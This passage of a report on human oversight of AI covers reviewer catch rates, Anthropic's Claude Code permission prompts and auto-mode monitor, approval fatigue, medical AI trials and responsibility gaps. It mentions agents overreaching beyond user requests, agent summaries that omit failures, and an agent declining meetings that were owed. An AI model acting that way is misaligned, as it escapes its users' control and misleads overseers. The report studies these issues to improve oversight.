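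Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary short prompt refused 45 per cent of the unsafe actions and 8.3 per cent of the safe ones. Others saw the user's original instruction, the agent's earlier steps and a statement of what the action would do overall. They refused 75.8 per cent of the unsafe actions and 14.2 per cent of the safe ones.

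The fuller display raised accuracy from 68 to 81 per cent in a test where half the actions were unsafe. But if letting through an unsafe action and refusing a safe one count as equally bad, each kind of review helps only when more than about 16 per cent of actions are unsafe. If just 100 of 10,000 actions were unsafe, people using the fuller display would let through 31 fewer unsafe actions than people using the simpler one, but refuse about 580 more safe ones. The fuller display would then be worth using if one unsafe action did more harm than about 19 needless refusals. These figures assume that people behave the same way when danger is rare, and Hossain and colleagues warn that they may not. The figures also rest on only 10 and 17 refusals of safe actions, out of 120 in each group.

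In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required.

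Some of the misses are debatable. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach because nobody had asked for the call, though many travellers would welcome it. An organisation has to decide what counts as an error, and tell its reviewers, before it can measure a catch rate.

### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer, and it used to ask for permission by default before doing so. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that used planted errors to measure how well people answer these requests.

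A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

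The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it had allowed. If either could have blocked a command, they would have stopped 89.6 per cent between them, so the testers would have added less than one percentage point. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode also caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed, where a second check was needed.

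Anthropic found that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. The company suspects that many people approve commands by reflex. The 97 per cent figure can't establish this, since most commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that users do disagree with the agent when they can judge what it proposes. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous plan.

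The 13.6 per cent catch rate may not apply to human review in general. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each saw only one planted command, and Anthropic's article doesn't explain how the researchers chose the commands. The article also gives no false override rate for the testers, so readers can't use the formula to calculate the testers' effect on total errors.

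Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans, and it promotes the mode as a way to let Claude work longer without interruption. The company reports that teams using the mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. This commercial interest doesn't make the study's figures wrong, but an independent group should repeat the test with its own commands.

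The company's other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic didn't assign users to either mode at random, so people who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

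An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives both error rates for the automated check, which wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Anthropic wrote that replacing careful manual approval with this check was "arguably a regression" and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

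The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads.

These are the results of the tests so far:

| Test | Reviewers | How often outputs were wrong | Catch rate | False override rate |
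|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller display | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors | 4 of 18 | About 33% | Not given |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted prompt per session | 13.6% | Not given |

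Reviewers caught a smaller share of errors in the tests where errors were rarer, which fits the evidence from airports. But the tests also differed in their tasks, reviewers and displays, so rarity may explain only part of the difference in catch rates.

### Approval fatigue

In Anthropic's test, people seemed to pay less attention as they reviewed more requests. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

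Tired users may also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

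Approval rates exclude people who have turned off the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks disabled. Many tools offer an "always allow" button, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that each click on it permanently expands what the agent can do without approval.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving. A developer could easily mistake them for growing trust. If the developer responds by asking for permission less often, it may be giving users what they want or removing a check they were too busy to use.

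Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. One group in Yan's experiment first wrote rules for what the agent could always do, could never do or had to ask about. They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed every action individually. Part of that difference may arise because their own rules determined which actions they saw. They felt about as much in control as the other groups but blocked less.

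### Reviewed AI against AI alone

Planted errors show how reviewers treat wrong outputs. To find out whether the review improves decisions overall, an organisation can compare the results of the AI alone, people alone, and people with the AI on the same cases. A vendor's claim that staff do better with its software than without it can be true even if the software alone would do better still.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. The researchers expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary, to average results from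 different tasks.

People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both by an average of 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
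|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. With the hotel reviews, the AI alone was wrong 27 per cent of the time, and people using it were wrong 31 per cent of the time. If people corrected 30 per cent of the AI's errors, for instance, the formula implies that they also replaced about 17 per cent of its correct answers with wrong ones.

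These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023, but newer evidence suggests that the problem has not faded. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

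AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures for the newer analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which would catch frequent mistakes but could miss occasional ones. The experiments also vary greatly, so readers can't use the average to predict what will happen in a particular hospital or benefits agency.

Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when they worked on the same part. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. A benefits agency could test this hypothesis by having staff contact claimants about missing documents while the software does the calculations, then comparing the results with those of staff who check every calculation.

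The agency also has to find out whether its software or its staff decide claims better on their own, so that it can compare staff using the software with the better of the two. It can give 500 old claims with known answers to the software, to staff working alone and to staff who see the software's output. If the software alone makes the fewest serious errors, the agency may still need human review because the law requires it or because claimants deserve someone who can explain the decision. But it could no longer justify that review as a way to make decisions more accurate.

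## Where human review cannot work and what can take its place

Organisations can respond to a low catch rate by training reviewers, giving them more time or changing what they see. For some tasks none of this will help enough, because nobody could check every case well.

### When checking every case fails

The most common obstacle to human review is the number of outputs. An agency that can't read 10,000 claims properly could hire more staff, but a shortage of time can be harder to fix. A bank has to approve or block a card payment while the customer waits at the till, and adding reviewers would not give each reviewer longer to think.

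Reviewers also need a way to check an AI's output without relying on the AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when reviewers have only a weak independent check. In British breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and further readers settle disagreements about whether to recall the woman for tests. The researchers took old scans from 45,602 women, replaced the second reader with Google's AI, and had pairs of readers settle the disputed cases. Records covering 39 months showed which women had cancer.

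The first reader or the AI flagged 32 per cent of the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, but after the pairs had decided, 9 per cent were still flagged. In all, the pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. They were still useful, because recalling everyone flagged by either the first reader or the AI would have meant about 3,900 more needless recalls.

In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had not marked the right place, so the readers had good reason to doubt it. In another 24, it had marked only the right place. A reader who sees nothing suspicious in the marked area can't tell an early cancer from a false alarm.

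Review can also fail when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. For diagnostic reasoning, the median score was 74 per cent among doctors with conventional resources and 76 per cent among those who could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4.

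Human review can still be useful when an AI is more accurate on average. Allegheny County's call workers could correct risk scores partly because they had heard the calls. Review is much less promising when the AI is more accurate and the reviewer has no information beyond what the AI used.

### The case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all these policies assume people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research contradicts this. London police using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American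 judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the software had recommended releasing.

Green also argues that if officials and the public believe a person will catch the errors, they have less reason to ask whether the government should use the system at all. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. Despite its worries about errors and bias, the court allowed this as long as judges used their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

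Green considers this reasoning circular because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the influence that worried the court.

Oversight rules can also shift blame to junior staff. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the software's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they decided to put such a system into use.

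Some objections to the use of AI would remain even if human reviewers made no mistakes. If a city has no right to track its residents' faces, carefully checking each match does not make the tracking legitimate, although it does make it look more respectable.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad. The radiologists in Moscow caught nearly all of their software's errors, and Green mentions the Allegheny study as an exception. The political claim is plausible but rests on individual cases, which don't show how many systems governments would have rejected without the promise of human review. The evidence supports a more limited conclusion, that organisations should not assume review works before testing it.

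### Proof before use

Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it for high-stakes decisions. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs, meaning judgement about the individual case:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
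|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

Calculating a pension from fixed rules needs little discretion, while choosing a prison sentence needs a lot. Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the rules are clear.

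If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The agency would test both claims first with ordinary volunteers, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use the system. It would publish the results and a plan for monitoring the system later, then wait for approval from the public or an elected body. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

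A successful test would not show that human review will keep working, because staff may become less careful after a year of routine work. Small agencies might struggle to pay for the experiments, though they could share results with other agencies that use the same software.

A more serious difficulty with Green's default is that when evidence is missing, people usually keep making the decision, even if nobody has measured their errors. Staff who wrongly refuse 8 per cent of claims could go on doing so while software that would wrongly refuse 4 per cent waits for approval. A fair test therefore has to measure errors in the agency's existing decisions too.

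### Dignity and the right to a human decision

Some arguments for human involvement do not depend on accuracy. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* argues that someone facing life in prison, or the loss of insurance cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for their life. It relies on "recognition respect", the respect people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. A judge shows this respect by making the judgement their own and accepting responsibility for it. Software can't do this, and an official who only reports the software's result doesn't. The person affected is therefore denied recognition respect even when the AI reaches the same decision as a human expert.

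Susienka thinks that decision-makers lose something too. A judge who has to sentence each defendant must keep asking whether the punishment is just, and correctly predicting the usual sentence doesn't answer that question.

This argument supports less of current practice than it may seem to. Susienka doubts that the power to override an AI is enough, because people under pressure to conform will seldom use it. A recruiter who rejects an applicant after a two-second glance hardly shows more respect than one who leaves the decision to software. So the argument favours having a judge decide a sentence over having a judge approve one proposed by an AI.

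Respect and accuracy can also conflict. Many patients would prefer a machine's correct diagnosis to a doctor's wrong one. Patients can often have both accuracy and respect, since software can help read the scan while a doctor explains the result and agrees on treatment with them. Sentencing is harder to divide this way because no later outcome can show how much mercy someone deserved.

Susienka wants public debate to settle which decisions people have a right to receive from a human. That debate should also consider any errors that human decisions would add. If humans make 20 more errors than AI in every 1,000 cases, some people will suffer those errors so that everyone can have a human decision.

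People also need somewhere to take an objection. An appeal can give them a human hearing even if nobody checked their case beforehand.

### How automation removes practice

In 1983, Bainbridge warned that automation leaves operators least ready when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. The problem comes from how the work is divided: the machine takes over the routine part of a job, and the operator steps in when something unusual happens. But the routine work also kept the operator in practice and aware of what was going on.

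Suppose a claims officer used to decide 40 claims a day. Software now decides 38 of them and leaves the officer the two strangest. These are harder than the average claim, and after a year the officer has little recent experience of ordinary claims to compare them with.

Drawing on Bainbridge's work, Green argues that organisations often automate a task because software does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the software. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, and Green describes the staff's position with Bainbridge's phrase "an impossible task".

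### Colonoscopy without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible adenomas, which are growths that may turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The study covered only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

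Zhou gives several reasons for caution. The study didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, and it didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how many adenomas they find. The later group also included more men, but men are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that any loss of skill mainly affected the detection of less dangerous growths.

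A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining, of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
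|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this largely disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. The results also don't rule out a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the study measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a hospital that uses AI every day and suddenly has to manage without it.

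Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate checks of how doctors perform with and without it.

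The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses. They added that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit.

### Agents that produce more than people can read

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent can produce reasoning, commands and files faster than its user can read them, so users take shortcuts. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code that passes automated tests is correct. As the agent does more of the work, the programmers become less familiar with the code they have to check.

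Training could make this worse. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success, a tired user who accepts a confident, easy-to-skim summary helps train the agent to write more like it. Later users may find it even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this loop is possible but don't demonstrate it in a working product.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people only have to judge a search engine's results, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while following a plan with many steps. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt.

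The evidence of lasting harm is still limited. Some of it consists of users' own accounts and early studies of tasks such as essay writing, and the Norwegian trial shows that a loss of skill isn't inevitable. But even a user who keeps all their skills can't read 500 pages of an agent's activity in ten minutes.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. Organisations can also look for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. These measures may keep reviewers alert, but they don't reduce how much reviewers have to review.

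### What can replace a check of every case

Each of the main alternatives catches some errors and misses others:

| Alternative | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing plans instead of steps | A wrong aim or method, before work starts | Departures from the plan and mistakes in the details |
| Sampling | Common errors, and how common they are | Most individual errors outside the sample |
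| Sending uncertain cases to people | Errors in cases the AI marks as doubtful | Confident errors |
| Automated checks | Breaches of rules, and problems the checker can recognise | Unforeseen harms and errors that the checker shares with the AI |
| Monitoring aggregate results | Poor overall accuracy, changes over time and differences between groups | Individual errors and a badly chosen measure of success |
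| Appeals | Errors that the affected person notices and can contest | Errors that people don't notice, can't contest or benefit from |
| Not using the system | All the errors the AI would have made | Errors that people make without it |

A person can read a one-page plan in minutes even if carrying it out takes 200 steps, and Anthropic's users rejected plans far more often than individual commands. But a plan to "delete temporary files" doesn't show that the agent will delete a folder where someone keeps invoices. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent finish a unit of work and then show all the changes together. Someone should also compare the agent's summary with the log of what it did, because the summary may leave out failures. If an action can't be undone, the agent has to perform it in a test copy first so that a person can review the result before it happens for real.

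**Sampling.** If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 per cent of cases, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If an agency decides 20,000 claims, about 200 will have the fault and the sample will include about three. The other 197 or so claimants benefit only if the agency works out what went wrong and searches the remaining claims for it.

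**Sending uncertain cases to people.** Suppose software decides 10,000 claims and marks 1,000 of them as uncertain. It gets 200 of the uncertain claims wrong, and 90 of the other 9,000. If staff decide the uncertain claims instead and get 100 wrong, total errors fall from 290 to 190. Staff reduce errors even though their 10 per cent error rate on these claims is much higher than the software's overall rate of 2.9 per cent, because the software gets 20 per cent of the same claims wrong. The 90 errors among the other claims remain, and staff lose practice on ordinary claims. Also giving staff a few randomly chosen routine claims would help with both problems, if they decided them without seeing the software's answers.

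Automated checks don't tire, and in Anthropic's test one stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. A simple rule can block every payment above 10,000 dollars, but it won't stop an agent from sending 9,000 dollars to the wrong supplier. A second AI may catch that error, unless it relies on the same incorrect record.

**Monitoring aggregate results.** Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they could not easily see how badly the model performed overall.

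Monitoring can overlook a fault if it uses the wrong measure. Sánchez also describes software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Its cost predictions were accurate, so checking them would not have exposed the problem. In a simulation that selected patients by a direct measure of illness instead, the share who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

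**Appeals.** Most wrong decisions can go unchallenged, as with the health insurer's refusals, and Green points out that many people don't know how to appeal or can't afford to. Appeals also mostly reveal errors that hurt the claimant, who may contest a wrongful refusal but has little reason to report an overpayment.

Green argues that officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they trust it only when people frequently override it. The argument is especially persuasive when an error would do irreversible harm and no other check could catch it in time. But people also make errors, and giving up a useful system can leave more of them uncorrected.

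### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden's breast-screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this method or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 per cent of these scans went to a single radiologist.

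| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. Screening found more cancers in the AI group, with no more false alarms. This is strong evidence that an organisation can give cases different amounts of human attention without making the results worse. The trial tested the sorting and the detection support together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

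The higher share of cancers found needs careful interpretation. For the AI group, the calculation is

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 per cent

The two kinds of cancer together came to about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Since the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that doctors would otherwise have found years later. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, but this could have been due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

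At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that AI can safely clear scans by itself. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimated the effect of letting it do so, using old scans from a sample with unusually many cancers. If radiologists had skipped every scan that the AI scored 5 or lower out of 10, they would have had 54 per cent fewer scans to read. They would also have missed 15 of the 949 cancers found at screening. Another 74 cancers among the low-scoring scans had appeared between screenings, so radiologists hadn't found those at screening either. Someone accountable to patients would have to decide whether halving the reading work justifies missing the 15 cancers.

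Other hospitals can't assume they would get the Swedish results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined several studies and found that, given one scan with cancer and one without, AI scores the scan with cancer higher about 89 per cent of the time. In a new screening programme, the figure could plausibly be from 73 to 96 per cent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British sites ran Google's system on current patients, without letting it affect their care, the scans differed enough from earlier ones that the system needed a new threshold. A hospital that copied the Swedish method without checking the threshold on its own scans could have too many of them read by only one radiologist, and its radiologists couldn't tell this from the scans in front of them.

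## Tracing responsibility after a harm

At four in the morning, a radiologist opens a head scan that the hospital's AI has marked as clear. The radiologist looks at it for 40 seconds, misses a thin bleed and signs the report. By the next evening, the patient has permanent brain damage.

An investigation then finds that management had cut the night shift from two radiologists to one when the hospital bought the detector. Staff complained about false alarms, so the senior radiologist raised the threshold for a flag without checking how many more bleeds the detector would miss. The developer knew from its own tests that the detector often missed thin bleeds on this hospital's type of scanner, but did not tell the hospital.

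### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly take responsibility. His reason, quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025), is that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". The argument relies on two traditional conditions for moral responsibility, which *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Coeckelbergh, 2021) traces to Aristotle. People must have control over what they do and know what they are doing. A developer can't foresee everything a learning machine will do, and its user may be unable to understand how it works or step in quickly enough.

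Calderonio imagines a car factory that runs by itself once somebody presses a start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute from other parts. If the car later fails, it seems harsh to put all the blame on the person who pressed the button. But somebody decided to let the robots improvise instead of stopping, and that person could have foreseen that the robots might build something unsafe. An investigator should look for such a person before concluding that there is a gap in responsibility.

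In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved can't explain what they did, because they don't understand the system.
- **Public accountability:** a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use the system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or don't act on it.

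Closing one responsibility gap can leave another open. If the hospital disciplines the radiologist, it has found someone to blame, but the patient's family may still not learn why the detector marked the scan as clear.

Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denied in the same year that there is any gap. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) summarises this kind of argument as the claim that moral institutions are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Even if nobody deserves blame, for example, people can still demand an explanation, compensation or a change to the system.

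Lima and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 200 people each, about bail decisions based on real cases from Florida. Participants blamed an AI about as much as a person doing the same task, and considered it about as liable. But they assigned duties, such as protecting defendants' rights, mainly to people. So ordinary judgements do adapt to AI, though not always usefully, because an AI has no money to pay compensation.

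Much of the disagreement between Matthias and Tigard depends on what counts as holding someone responsible. If only deserved blame counts, some harms will have nobody responsible for them, but there will be far fewer of these if explanations and compensation also count.

Responsibility for the missed bleed is hard to trace because several people contributed to it. This is not a case of Matthias's gap, since the developer knew about the weakness and management could foresee that one radiologist would have less time for each scan.

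### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, when writing about government officials. If many people contribute to a decision, each can truthfully say they did not make it alone. Thompson wanted to judge each official by their own contribution, and by whether ignorance or pressure excuses it, rather than blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. The Robodebt inquiry similarly made separate findings about the minister and the head of the department.

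Individual contributions can be hard to separate, even with perfect data. Suppose the detector used to miss 20 per cent of thin bleeds, and misses 40 per cent at the new threshold. When it misses one, the radiologist on duty also misses it 10 per cent of the time with a colleague on the shift, and 30 per cent of the time alone. The table shows how many of 1,000 thin bleeds nobody would find, if radiologists find all those the detector flags:

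| | Two radiologists | One radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 20 | 60 |
| New threshold | 40 | 120 |

The two changes together added 100 missed bleeds. The new threshold alone would have added 20, and the staff cut alone would have added 40. The other 40 came only from the combination, so the senior radiologist and management could each blame the other for them. A court could divide responsibility for them by some rule, but the figures alone don't determine which rule is fair.

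### Meaningful human control

In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over an automated system, tracking and tracing. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains them, tracking means that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. Tracing means that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

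A system can track some reasons but not others. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and still take a fast, risky route when its passenger cares more about getting home safely. In the hospital, raising the threshold addressed complaints about false alarms, but nobody checked whether the detector still found dangerous bleeds.

Tracing fails more clearly, because nobody understood how the detector would perform in that department at night. The radiologist knew about the workload but not the scanner fault, and the developer knew about the fault but not the staff cut. Management is still responsible for choosing to use the detector without making sure that someone understood how it would perform there.

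### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The blame falls on the nearest operator, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After a fault shut down the reactor, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room did not directly display the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

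Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The operators had made it worse, but they had acted on misleading information from a control room that others had designed. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and cut corners on valve tests. A presidential commission described such wider problems but wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

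Elish sees the same danger for the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the self-driving car and take over in an emergency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

These cases illustrate the pattern but can't show how common it is. An operator in a moral crumple zone may deserve part of the blame, but it is a mistake to stop the investigation there. If the hospital only disciplines the radiologist, the next person on the night shift will work with the same detector, threshold and staffing.

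### Answering without blame

Baum and colleagues distinguish blame from answerability, the duty to explain and justify what happened. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Over time, the agent declines so many meetings that a student no longer gets proper supervision. The head didn't see the individual refusals, but the student can still demand an answer.

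The head might justify the refusals by showing that more urgent work had to come first. Or the head might offer an excuse, admitting that the agent's instructions should have protected supervision meetings but arguing that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem. If neither answer is convincing, the head may deserve blame.

Baum and colleagues call this answerability strict because the head owes an answer even when not at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against what they did. Someone who couldn't foresee the harm had no such chance. Kiener replies that they had an earlier chance, when they could have taken precautions against that type of harm.

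This reply is more convincing when applied to the people who set the conditions than to the reviewer who works under them. Management, the senior radiologist and the developer could all have taken precautions before the night shift began. The reviewing radiologist could decide how carefully to read the scan, and perhaps whether to ask for help, but had no control over the threshold or the staffing.

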